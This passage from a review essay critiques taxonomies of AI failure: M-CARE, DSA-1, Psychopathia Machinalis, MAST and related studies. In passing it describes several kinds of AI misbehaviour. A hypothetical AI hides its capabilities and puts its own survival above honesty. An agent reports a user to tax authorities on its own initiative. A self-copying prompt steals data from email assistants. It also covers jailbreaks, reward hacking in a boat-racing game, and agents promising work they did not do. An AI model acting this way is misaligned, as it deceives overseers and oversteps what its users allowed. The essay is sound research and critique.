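| Codenames | Clues linking at least three words | 54% | 76% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Chess | Share of games drawn | 56% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Jeong rescaled the differences for Avalon, Codenames and chess but does not explain how. Avalon and Codenames have the same simple difference but very different index values, and chess has the largest difference of the three but the lowest index. He warns that the index values are not directly comparable and should be treated only as a ranking. He calls the ranking robust, but for these three games it depends on the unexplained rescaling.

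Jeong's explanation for the ranking is plausible. He argues that instructions matter less when a game offers many moves, when the model knows the game well, and when the instruction concerns a long-term plan instead of the next move. He added the last factor because poker ranked above Avalon despite offering more choices. Five games are too few to show how much each factor matters.

The poker results are convincing without the index. Haiku folded before the first shared cards were dealt in 52% of hands when it had no strategy instruction, and in 91% when told to play cautiously. Its rate of raising increased from 21% to 52% when it was told to bluff often.

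### Twenty cases from one research group

The Trust Game experiment is the only M-CARE case at Level 3 on the four-level scale. Eleven cases are at Level 2 and eight at Level 1. None has reached Level 4, which requires independent replication.

All eight Level 1 cases come from posts by one agent, Hazel_OC, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jeong acknowledges that the agent's reports may be inaccurate and that humans may have helped design its tests. The agent reported failing to ask questions, continuing with tasks it should have abandoned, promising work it did not do, and sounding confident without good grounds. Jeong notes that these four conditions may belong to a single pattern. As with depression and anxiety, finding them together does not establish whether they are separate disorders, but observing other agents could show whether they also occur separately.

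The 20 cases are also less independent than they appear. Jeong says that the four cases from published sources describe phenomena documented by researchers with no connection to M-CARE, but one of the four, the reclassification of Mistral, comes from his own earlier paper. Mistral's results in Agora-12 appear again as a separate case, Extreme Persona Sensitivity. Both papers also credit Claude models with substantial help in the research. *M-CARE* credits them with experiments and data analysis, and they were also the main subjects of its featured experiment.

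Jeong lists other limitations. The SIBO results come from games and may not apply to ordinary use, most of the experiments involved models from one company, and a single research group documented every case. He has released the format and cases and invites others to test them.

Others could also test whether raters agree. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong says the structure of his criteria ensures that they will, but he reports no test. The DSM-5 field trials give reason for doubt, because raters using explicit criteria did not agree well on major depression. A test of M-CARE would have to allow for cases that belong to more than one category. If one rater put Shell Rigidity Syndrome under RLHF and another put it under Shell-Core Override, each would have chosen a category that Jeong accepts. Researchers could allow for this by asking raters to answer yes or no for each category and calculating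 a separate kappa for each.

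## DSA-1 and Psychopathia Machinalis: two manuals modelled on the DSM

Jeong started from individual cases and grouped them. Two manuals published in 2025, before his papers, tried to cover the whole field at once. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), published in August, described 32 "dysfunctions" of AI systems. In October, *Medicine for artificial intelligence* introduced 45 "disorders" in a manual called DSA-1, the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders, version 1. Like the DSM, both manuals give each condition a name and diagnostic criteria, but they also list presumed causes and remedies. Watson and Hessami treat the comparison with mental illness as a metaphor, while *Medicine for artificial intelligence* takes it more literally.

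### 45 disorders in nine chapters

The DSA-1 researchers collected AI failures from incident databases, academic papers and news reports. They looked for recurring patterns, grouped them by shared symptoms or causes, and put each disorder in a chapter named after the function that fails. The manual is a free website, and Medicine for AI's *Full Classification Overview* lists its contents.

| Chapter | Disorders | Example |
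|---|---|---|
| A: Input and perception | 4 | Over-literal Interpretation Disorder |
| B: Knowledge and memory | 4 | Catastrophic Forgetting Disorder |
| C: Reasoning and cognition | 8 | Hallucination Disorder |
| D: Goal alignment | 4 | Clarification Deficit Disorder |
| E: Ethics and values | 3 | Bias Propagation Disorder |
| F: Social interaction and communication | 5 | Inappropriate Refusal Syndrome |
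| G: Learning and optimisation | 8 | Overfitting Syndrome |
| H: Self-modelling and metacognition | 4 | Confidence Calibration Disorder |
| I: Security and infrastructure | 5 | System-Prompt Leakage Disorder |

Classifying some failures by symptom and others by cause creates overlaps. Overfitting Syndrome is a training fault in which a model learns its examples too closely to handle new ones, while Irrelevant Answer Disorder is a symptom that users see. A chatbot that gives irrelevant answers because it is overfitted could receive both diagnoses, although an engineer would see one fault and its effect.

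In DSA-1, a disease is any anomaly that can be classified, so it need not be harmful or persistent. A single odd reply counts if the manual has a name for it. DSA-1 is also unclear about what a diagnosis achieves. It defines diagnosis as sorting abnormal outputs into categories, but then describes it as finding the underlying condition that produced them. These are different tasks, in the same way that a doctor can identify a rash as dermatitis at a glance but must investigate further to learn that the patient's watch strap caused it.

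### One entry in full

Medicine for AI's *Chapter A* begins with Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder. The entry has seven parts:

- **Definition:** small, malicious changes to an input seriously disrupt the model's judgement, even if a person would not be misled by them.
- **Diagnostic criteria:** altered images or specially written prompts reliably make the model malfunction.
- **Presumed mechanism:** some researchers blame the non-linear way networks process information, and others blame their linearity.
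- **Symptoms:** for example, the model identifies a picture of a turtle as a rifle.
- **Evaluation metrics:** the difference in error rate between normal and altered inputs.
- **Presumed interventions:** training on altered inputs, filtering inputs, sturdier designs, detection of unusual inputs, and regular security tests.
- **Prognosis:** controllable but difficult to cure.

The criteria add that a model qualifies if someone can quantify its vulnerability, for instance as the success rate of attacks, but they set no minimum rate. Read literally, they would cover a model on which one attack in 10,000 succeeds. According to the prognosis section, nobody has built a fully resistant model, so every model in use might have the disorder. The DSM, by contrast, sets a threshold of five symptoms for depression, which is arbitrary but excludes some people.

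Other criteria add little to the list of symptoms. Medicine for AI's *Chapter I* includes Session-Cross-Contamination Disorder, in which a chatbot service shows one user another user's data. The criterion is that other users' thread titles or messages appear on the screen. The symptoms are incorrect chat titles or content, and other users' identifiers in the sidebar. The criterion gives no way to rule out an innocent explanation, such as two people sharing an account.

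The same chapter contains Guardrail Evasion Disorder, which applies when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that reliably gets a model to break its safety rules. A jailbreak also meets the criteria for Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder, because it is a specially written prompt that makes a model malfunction.

### Subtypes of hallucination

Medicine for AI's *Chapter C* divides Hallucination Disorder into three subtypes:

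- **Retrieval-gap hallucination:** the model fills a gap in its training data with likely text, such as an invented paper or law. The suggested treatment is to let it retrieve documents from an outside source.
- **Compression-loss hallucination:** the model misstates facts from a long input, because part of the text no longer fits in its working context or because summarising distorts it. The suggested treatment is a memory module.
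- **Style-induced hallucination:** the error occurs when the user asks for a creative style, such as a story or a joke.

These subtypes could be useful because they point to different fixes. Suppose one chatbot, given no documents, invents a funder for the Osaka trial, while another reads a 200-page report on the trial and gives the wrong number of patients. A search tool might help the first, but the second already had the right number in the report. The three subtypes are incomplete, however, because none obviously covers tests that reward guessing, which Kalai and colleagues say cause many false answers.

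Chapter C also lists Prompt-Induced Hallucination Disorder separately. A request for a style is part of the prompt, so a false statement in a limerick about the Osaka trial could belong under either heading. Medicine for AI's list has other similar-sounding pairs, such as Overconfidence Bias Disorder in Chapter C and Confidence Calibration Disorder in Chapter H. Sensor Integration Disorder and Crossmodal Reasoning Failure Disorder both seem to cover a model that cannot combine images with text. Two careful raters could choose different labels in each of these cases.

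### A false murder accusation, grade 4

DSA-1 grades severity by harm to people: no identifiable harm (1), mild (2), moderate (3) or severe (4). The researchers compare these grades with the stages doctors use for heart failure. Medicine for AI's *Case Studies* applies the grades to real incidents, including ChatGPT's false statement that a man had killed his children.

When the man asked ChatGPT for information about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It mixed this story with correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. The diagnosis in the case report is retrieval-gap hallucination, with a grade of 4 because of the high risk of severe damage to his reputation.

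The report gives two reasons for the diagnosis: ChatGPT produced a detailed but false account of a crime, and it included true personal facts in that account. Both reasons describe the output, so they support the general label "hallucination" but not the subtype, which depends on how the error arose. The correct details suggest that the model had some information about the man, but the report does not explain why the model made up the murder.

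The grades also combine harm that has happened with harm that might happen. A newspaper's summer reading list with invented books gets grade 3 for causing moderate harm. Commercial face-recognition programs get the same grade for the risk of discrimination. They misidentified the gender of fewer than 0.8% of light-skinned men, but more than 20% of darker-skinned women in one program and 34% in two others. An image classifier that mistook a slightly altered picture of a cat for guacamole gets grade 1. The same weakness in a self-driving car's camera could kill someone, so the grade depends on how people use a model as well as on the fault.

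### What the DSA-1 researchers concede

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* states that its authors produced several drafts with the help of language models and edited them by hand, without seeking agreement from a panel of experts. One reference in Chapter A still carries the tracking tag of a link copied from ChatGPT. The sources are skewed towards well-publicised cases in English, and language models are over-represented compared with robots and control systems.

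The researchers also admit that, for some disorders, they have not fully separated the symptoms from the diagnostic criteria. Each chapter has a diagnostic flowchart, but they have not systematically worked out which competing conditions a rater should consider. They propose that expert panels agree on minimum criteria, test them on shared cases and measure how well raters agree. This approach follows DSM-III, which they credit with making psychiatric diagnosis reproducible, although explicit criteria did not guarantee agreement in the DSM-5 field trials.

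### Seven axes of dysfunction

Watson and Hessami use a stricter definition than DSA-1. They define a "synthetic pathology" as a persistent, maladaptive departure from normal or intended operation that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). Isolated errors and simple bugs do not count. To be included in the taxonomy, a dysfunction must also have a plausible and distinct cause specific to AI.

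They developed the taxonomy in four stages, without experiments:

1. They reviewed research on AI safety, psychology and related fields for known failures.
2. They collected public reports of strange AI behaviour and looked for recurring patterns.
3. They used human psychopathology to arrange the patterns along seven axes.
4. They revised the categories to reduce overlap.

They preferred psychopathology to engineering methods such as fault trees because psychiatry studies persistent behaviour that emerges from a complex adaptive system, the brain. Fault trees trace a breakdown to combinations of component failures.

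| Axis | What fails | Dysfunctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowing | 5 | Falsified Introspection: misleading accounts of its own reasoning |
| Cognitive | Thinking | 7 | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: pointless reasoning loops |
| Alignment | Following human intent | 2 | Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome: moral caution that gets in the way of ordinary tasks |
| Ontological | Self-representation | 7 | Hallucination of Origin: an invented life story |
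| Tool and interface | Acting through tools | 2 | Tool–Interface Decontextualization: instructions lose their context on the way to a tool |
| Memetic | Resisting harmful ideas | 3 | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: a delusion shared with a user |
| Revaluation | Keeping its values | 6 | Terminal Value Rebinding: a goal keeps its wording but changes its meaning |

*Psychopathia Machinalis* calls hallucination Synthetic Confabulation, or *Confabulatio Simulata* in mock Latin. The paper's tables profile the condition, and a supplement contains the formal criteria for every condition. The core symptoms are plausible but false outputs and high confidence in them. The condition affects language models, occurs in episodes, and arises from noisy or fictional training data and from human feedback that rewards plausible answers. It remains stable if untreated, and engineers can reduce it by tying answers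 to reliable sources. The paper's example is a lawyer whose research with ChatGPT produced fictitious court cases.

Watson and Hessami rate the systemic risk of this condition as low. Their scale measures how far a problem might spread or corrupt the system itself, whereas DSA-1's measures harm to people. ChatGPT's murder accusation could therefore be rated low-risk in Psychopathia Machinalis and grade 4 in DSA-1 on the same facts.

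At least one entry conflicts with the definition of a synthetic pathology. In March 2023 a caching error in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Such an error could occur on any website with user accounts, and DSA-1 treats it as an infrastructure problem. *Psychopathia Machinalis* calls it Cross-Session Context Shunting and lists it as an epistemic dysfunction, a failure of knowing, although its own table attributes it to an "implementation bug".

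Watson and Hessami describe the taxonomy as a first attempt and expect to merge or add categories. They also expect the axes to overlap and one dysfunction to lead to another.

### Twelve raters and twenty cases

Watson and Hessami did test whether people agree on the labels. They recruited 12 people by inviting colleagues. Three described themselves as novices, six as adept and three as experts. Participants read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of the raters chose the most popular answer. For one pair of experts, Cohen's kappa was 0.70, which Watson and Hessami call substantial agreement.

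The 83.8% is inflated because each rater's own vote helped determine the most popular answer. If 12 people chose at random among three options, on average about 48% of them would still pick whichever option turned out to be most popular.

The kappa is a better measure but rests on very little data. If chance agreement was one in three, the two experts must have agreed on 16 of the 20 cases:

(0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70

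One more disagreement would have reduced kappa to 0.63. The paper also gives a figure for only one of the three possible pairs of experts.

The test was easier than real diagnosis. Raters chose from three dysfunctions instead of 32, and could not answer that none applied. Some descriptions also nearly gave the answer away, because raters could have matched the wording to an option without knowing the taxonomy. One description ended by noting that Google's chatbot LaMDA was "expressing fear of deletion", and an option read "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted".

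The lack of a "none of these" option matters most in cases where no answer fits. In one case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game circled the same spot for points and never finished the race. Raters could choose Parasitic Hyperempathy (being so "nice" that it lies or fails its task), Goal-Genesis Delirium (inventing its own goals) or Inverse Reward Internalization (pursuing the opposite of its goals). The program was maximising the score its designers had given it, so it had not invented or reversed a goal. DSA-1 classifies the same incident as Goal Misalignment Disorder, which fits better. Another case described a church that an engineer had founded to worship AI, which involved no AI malfunction.

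The study shows that people can usually pick the same label from a short list when someone has already written a clear description. A harder test would give raters the original logs and the whole manual, and include some healthy systems.

### The argument over psychiatric names

The idea of a DSM for AI is several years older than both manuals. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) argued that AI was becoming too complex for formal proofs that a system stays under control. They suggested that engineers study AI failures the way psychologists and psychiatrists study human disorders. For example, a program that learns from rewards might develop something like an addiction if it kept seeking large rewards at the expense of its long-term objective. Engineers could retrain it in controlled situations, as in behavioural therapy,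 or adjust its reward signals, as with medication.

Behzadan and colleagues called for a catalogue modelled on DSM-5, with experimentally verified disorders. DSA-1 and Psychopathia Machinalis, both from 2025, are modelled on the DSM, but most of the disorders they list have not been verified experimentally.

Watson and Hessami defend psychiatric language partly as a shared vocabulary for researchers, developers and policymakers. They also claim that it helps people foresee problems. They imagine an AI that wrongly associates its safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions. It avoids those questions, then hides its ability to answer them, and eventually puts its own survival above honesty. An engineer who saw only the dishonesty might correct that and leave the false association in place. The example is plausible but hypothetical, so it does not yet show that the manual helps people foresee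 problems.

DSA-1 points to the term "computer virus", introduced in 1984, which changed how people thought about malicious software. The comparison worked because computer viruses, like biological ones, spread by copying themselves from host to host, so measures like quarantine carried over. A psychiatric name would be useful in the same way if something known about the human disorder, such as its course or treatment, turned out to be true of the machine.

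Critics mainly object that psychiatric names imply feelings or processes that nobody has shown to exist in AI. Watson and Hessami say that their framework is "analogical, not literal" and describes only behaviour, but some of their entries go further. They attribute Covert Capability Concealment, in which an AI hides what it can do, to "perceived fear of repercussions", and they predict that Existential Anxiety will worsen with self-awareness. The DSA-1 researchers argue that AI can literally have diseases because it resembles the human brain in structure and function. They cite evidence that advanced models represent objects much as people do, but this similarity does not show that models and brains break down in the same way.

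Another objection is that the manuals mix observed failures with speculative ones. The most extreme entry in *Psychopathia Machinalis* is Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI invents new values and discards human constraints. Watson and Hessami expect it only in systems far more autonomous than today's. Their real-life example is an agent doing tax research that decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so with outdated software. By contrast, Contagious Misalignment Syndrome has experimental support, since researchers built a prompt that copied itself between AI email assistants and stole data.

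Both conditions have the same format and the same "critical" risk rating, so a reader could easily think the evidence for them is equally good. The Live Science headline *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* made no distinction. Jeong's M-CARE reports at least give each case a level of evidence, and these manuals could do the same for each disorder.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) summarises related criticism of psychological research on AI. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers must rule out that a model is playing a character or continuing a story before they claim to have found a human-like process. LaMDA's remark that being turned off would be "like death" illustrates the problem, because many machines in science fiction fear being switched off. Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that gave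 psychological tests to language models. Most of the studies had not checked whether the tests work in models as they do in people, or whether the questions were in the models' training data.

### Depression-like patterns inside language models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence inside the model instead of relying on its answers. They used the network theory of mental disorders, which holds that symptoms cause one another. Guilt may lead to low mood and low mood to hopelessness, which makes the guilt worse. This cycle can continue after the original trigger has gone. Lee and colleagues chose the theory because they could apply it to a machine without assuming that the machine has a body or feelings.

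One study of 12 open models used a modified sparse autoencoder to find activation patterns that corresponded to 12 symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. Strengthening a pattern made the model's text express that symptom.

To find out whether symptoms spread and persist, the researchers had each model answer 30 questions about the symptoms in 50 successive rounds. For each question, the model could see its answers from the previous round to the other 29, but not to that one. The researchers strengthened one pattern during the first 25 rounds and then stopped. In Qwen3-32B, the model they describe in most detail, the activity spread to other symptoms, and much of it continued after they stopped. Symptoms of depression mostly activated one another, as did symptoms of mania, with weaker links between the two groups.

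The patterns also affected behaviour in simulated encounters with another model. Strengthening "negativity bias", for example, made the model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues told models to return to normal. They compared prompts that activated a single symptom with prompts that activated several, and controlled for the strength of activation. A model replied "I do not experience self-esteem" when a single symptom was active, but continued to describe itself as unworthy when several were. Larger models generally followed the instruction better, but the added difficulty of correcting combined symptoms also grew with size. In most models with fewer than 4 billion weights, combined symptoms were easier to correct than single ones.

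This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the researchers changed something inside the model and predicted the result from a theory. But the persistence could also have a simpler explanation. After round 25, the model was still reading 29 answers it had written under the influence of the strengthened pattern, and gloomy text tends to be followed by more gloomy text.

Lee and colleagues accept that matching patterns in the training text explains part of their results, but consider this compatible with their own account. They also argue that a mere tendency to stay coherent would have made single symptoms harder to correct than combined ones, but they found the opposite in larger models. They say their findings should not be read as evidence that models suffer or have mental disorders in a clinical sense. The experiments also do not show that a model develops these states by itself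 in ordinary use, because the researchers induced them.

### Three conditions for a psychiatric claim

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for evidence that a state in a machine corresponds to a process behind a human disorder. They apply the criteria to 43 published studies, most of which use psychiatric terms for a machine.

| Criterion | Question | Main test | Results in 43 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
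| Cause | Did something change in the machine, and did its history cause the change? | Compare it with an identical copy that did not have that history | 11 met it, 25 partly met it, 7 did not test it |
| Alternatives | Could anything other than a process shared with people explain the change? | Rule out each other explanation, especially that the model is continuing familiar text | None met it, 15 partly met it, 14 did not test it, 13 had data that favoured another explanation; not applicable to 1 |
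| Correspondence | Does the change match one theory of the human process and not its rivals? | Intervene where the theories predict different results | None met it, 8 partly met it, 35 did not test it |

The criterion about alternatives is especially hard for language models, because their training text describes how people react to distress. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. It scored in the range for little or no anxiety when given only the questions, and in the high-anxiety range when first given an account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush. A relaxation text then partly lowered the score. These changes could reflect something like anxiety, or just the answers that people usually give after such texts.

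To compare these explanations, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish anxiety from a likely continuation of the text. The correct predictions do not rule out anxiety in GPT-4, since a model with anxiety would give the same answers.

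Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast predicted, and the difference persisted when the researchers repeated the test. They regard this as a reason to examine the model's internals, not as evidence that it had been anxious.

Training can also put a state into a model's weights, where there is no text for a forecaster to read. In that case, Schulz and Scheuber recommend giving an untrained copy the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If this "told copy" behaves the same way as the trained model, the change may come from what the examples describe rather than from the experience of training. None of the 43 studies used a forecast or a told copy to rule out this explanation.

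Research on learned helplessness shows what the correspondence criterion requires. Dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Under a rival theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and an animal with control learns to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. In 2005 Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. The next day, in a new task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted.

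A comparable experiment on an AI model would switch off an internal component when two theories of a disorder predict different effects from doing so. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that this is still rarely possible, because current models seldom have components that researchers can separate cleanly.

The criteria also expose a weakness in the study by Lee and colleagues. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an activation pattern derived from texts about a symptom may represent a character that the model learned from its training text. Lee and colleagues found their patterns using sentences labelled by symptom, so their models might have been playing a depressed person. They considered this explanation but objected that "persona" is too vague to test. Schulz and Scheuber propose testing it by telling a copy of the model to act the character, without strengthening the pattern, and checking whether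 it behaves the same way.

Schulz and Scheuber's audit also has limits. Two language models rated the studies, and no person checked the ratings. The models agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43 studies (a kappa of 0.92), but agreed less well on the alternatives criterion. One of the studies was the researchers' own, and they tried the forecasting method on only one published result.

Many entries in the two manuals make no claim about a human process, so they do not need to pass this test. Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder, for example, would be useful if raters agreed on when it applied and it helped engineers choose a repair. Existential Anxiety would have to meet all three criteria if the name were meant to describe more than a model writing about fearing shutdown.

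## MAST: failure categories built from the logs of multi-agent systems

Researchers can also classify AI failures without borrowing from medicine. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read logs of multi-agent systems, noted what went wrong and built categories from their notes, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Raters can still disagree about its labels, and a label may still fail to identify a cause.

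### Agents and execution traces

Cemri and colleagues define an agent as a language model with instructions, a record of the conversation and a way to act, such as running code. A multi-agent system connects several agents and sets rules for how they work together. ChatDev, one of the systems in the study, imitates a software company. Its agents have titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer, and they exchange messages until they have written a program. The agents may all run on the same language model, with different instructions.

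An execution trace is the log of one run, including the agents' messages, the tools they used and the results. The traces in the study averaged more than 15,000 lines. A user who asked for a chess game might see only that it allows illegal moves, while someone with the trace could find out which agent wrote the faulty code and whether another agent tested it. Traces contain text, not activations, so all the failures in MAST are extrinsic phenomena in Jeong's sense.

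### From notes to 14 failure modes

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers develop categories from their data instead of choosing them beforehand. They began with open coding, which means attaching a short description to each notable event without a fixed list of labels. A note might read "reviewer approves the code without running it". They compared new notes with earlier ones and grouped similar events until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces. The analysis involved six expert annotators and covered 150 traces from five systems.

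Three annotators then labelled some of the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They repeated this over several rounds and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, while MAST has 14 in three.

To label more traces than people could read, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples. The model matched the experts on 94% of its decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% overstates how well it detects failures, because most failure modes are absent from most traces. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. These figures imply that about 16% of the experts' labels were "present", so an annotator that never reported a failure would have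 matched the experts on about 84% of decisions.

The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems. The table gives each failure mode's share.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent violates a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
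| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly repeat completed work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
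| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the goal | 6.2% |
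| | No or incomplete verification | Agents omit some or all checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but do so badly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of traces. A single trace can contain several failures, so step repetition can account for 15.7% of failures without occurring in 15.7% of runs. Cemri and colleagues also found some of the modes in successful runs, since agents can repeat a step or skip a check and still produce the right answer.

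The names of MAST's failure modes mostly describe behaviour, but the category name "system design issues" suggests a cause, which the log may not be enough to confirm. An agent that repeats a step, for example, might do so because its language model is weak. M-CARE's categories, by contrast, are mostly based on cause.

### One run in six steps

A short invented trace shows how the labels work. The system has three agents: a planner, a searcher and a checker.

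| Step | Event | MAST failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks for the cheapest train from Osaka to Tokyo on Friday that arrives before noon | None |
| 2 | The planner asks the searcher for Friday's cheapest train and leaves out the deadline | Information withholding, or disobey task specification |
| 3 | The searcher finds a train that arrives at 2 p.m. | None, because the searcher followed its instructions |
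| 4 | The checker, which has the user's full request, rejects the train without giving a reason | Information withholding |
| 5 | The searcher runs the same search twice more and gets the same train | Step repetition, or fail to ask for clarification |
| 6 | The planner gives up and tells the user that there is no suitable train, although there are several | Premature termination |

Step 5 fits two failure modes. A rater will choose step repetition if they focus on what the searcher did, or failure to ask for clarification if they focus on what it should have done. MAST allows both labels, but the event then counts twice in the totals. If the rater has to pick one, the choice determines whether the event counts as a system design issue or as inter-agent misalignment.

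The first error occurs at step 2, where the planner leaves out the deadline. If the planner had passed it on, the searcher could have found a suitable train and the later errors would not have occurred. A developer who saw only the label "step repetition" might forbid repeated searches. The run would end sooner, but the user would still have no train. A list of the failure modes in a trace does not show which error led to which.

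Raters may disagree about where a failure began even when they have the full log. In this run, correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have changed the outcome, since the checker could have mentioned the deadline at step 4. Choosing the earlier step is a convention that makes sense if the aim is to prevent errors, but a developer who wants the system to recover from errors might care more about step 4.

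*AgentAsk* (2025), based on an audit of 824 logs, describes how one faulty message can start a chain of errors that makes the whole system fail. In later studies, people tried to locate the source of such failures. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently identified the agent responsible and the step where the failure originated. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

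*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found much less agreement when annotators could mark several steps in a trace. Of the steps that at least one annotator blamed for a failure, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. The paper argues that automated fault-finding should therefore no longer be tested on the assumption that each failure has one correct location.

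### What the kappa of 0.88 covers

The raters who reached the agreement score of 0.88 had helped write the definitions they were applying, and had discussed their disagreements and revised the wording between rounds. The score therefore shows that a small team could learn to apply its own rules consistently, which is a necessary first step, but not how well a developer who had only read the definitions would agree with the raters. The DSM-5 field trials were a harder test because they involved clinicians in ordinary practice.

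Cemri and colleagues also tested MAST on two systems they had not used to develop it, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and reported a kappa of 0.79. This suggests that the definitions work beyond the original five systems, although the team that ran the test had also created the definitions.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper from another group, suggests how well raters might agree before they discuss their differences. It uses its own scheme of only four categories, which should be easier to apply than MAST's 14 modes. Three people labelled 536 cases, and the paper calculated agreement from their answers before any discussion. Any two of them chose the same main category about 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.62. When they could choose several categories, all three picked exactly the same set in 52% of cases. Most of the difficulty concerned repeated or stalled progress, which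 is close to MAST's most common mode.

Automated annotators can disagree too. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models given the same answers and definitions sometimes assigned different causes of failure. The models saw only the system's final response and the correct answer, so they lacked the evidence in a trace. A developer comparing MAST results from two studies should still check whether both used the same annotator.

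### Attempts to fix the failures

A classification for engineers should help them repair systems. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, which had completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer instructions about each agent's role raised this to 11 tasks (34.4%). The other change let work go back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with the reviewers' comments. With this change, ChatDev completed 13 tasks (40.6%).

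Both changes addressed problems the researchers had seen in the traces, so the results are encouraging. But a difference of three or even five tasks out of 32 could be due to chance, and the better version still failed on 19 tasks.

The researchers also changed AG2, which they tested on mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a new prompt with instructions for checking the answer raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while rearranging the agents made almost no difference. With the newer GPT-4o, both changes helped. The best repair may therefore depend on both the language model and the failure mode. Cemri and colleagues concluded that small adjustments would not be enough and that many systems need deeper design changes.

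### Where MAST fits other systems

By October 2026 several groups had reused MAST. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied it to agents that can consult a stronger model, and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label for each failed run. Unlike kappa, that percentage is not corrected for chance agreement. On a test of real software problems, verification failures were common in every version of the system. When something outside the agent controlled the timing of consultations, many new failures appeared, particularly cases where the agent ignored the advice.

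This result does not mean that consultation made the agents worse overall. An agent that never consults anyone cannot ignore another agent's advice, so whether some failures can occur depends on the design. *Ask Your Advisor* warns about this and does not treat MAST labels as evidence that a particular consultation caused a failure.

Other researchers had to change MAST's categories to suit their systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It dropped the category for disobeying a role, because a lone agent has no separate role to abandon. It also split step repetition into two categories, depending on whether the agent failed to make a new plan or ignored feedback from the computer.

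*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise there in their original form, because they assume a shared process. Other modes change meaning. For instance, an agent negotiating for a buyer should withhold the buyer's maximum price from the seller's agent, so the failure would be to reveal it.

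Some events do not fit any of the 14 modes well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to reach a consensus and settled on a midpoint. The paper calls mode 2.4 the closest match and describes that mode as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding. If researchers use one code for two different failures, they cannot safely combine their counts.

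The broadest criticism of MAST is that it leaves out many types of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes 65 types based on published research and problems recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It found that 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. In a closer check of 50 cases, MAST appeared unable to express 39 when the cases were read directly and 33 when they were matched by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

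The gap also partly reflects a difference in purpose. The GitHub cases include faults that occur while people build, connect and maintain a system, whereas MAST comes from logs of systems already running. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* acknowledges that MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, so a team investigating why its agents keep misunderstanding one another might prefer MAST's 14 modes to the 65 types.

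### Microsoft's taxonomy and attackers

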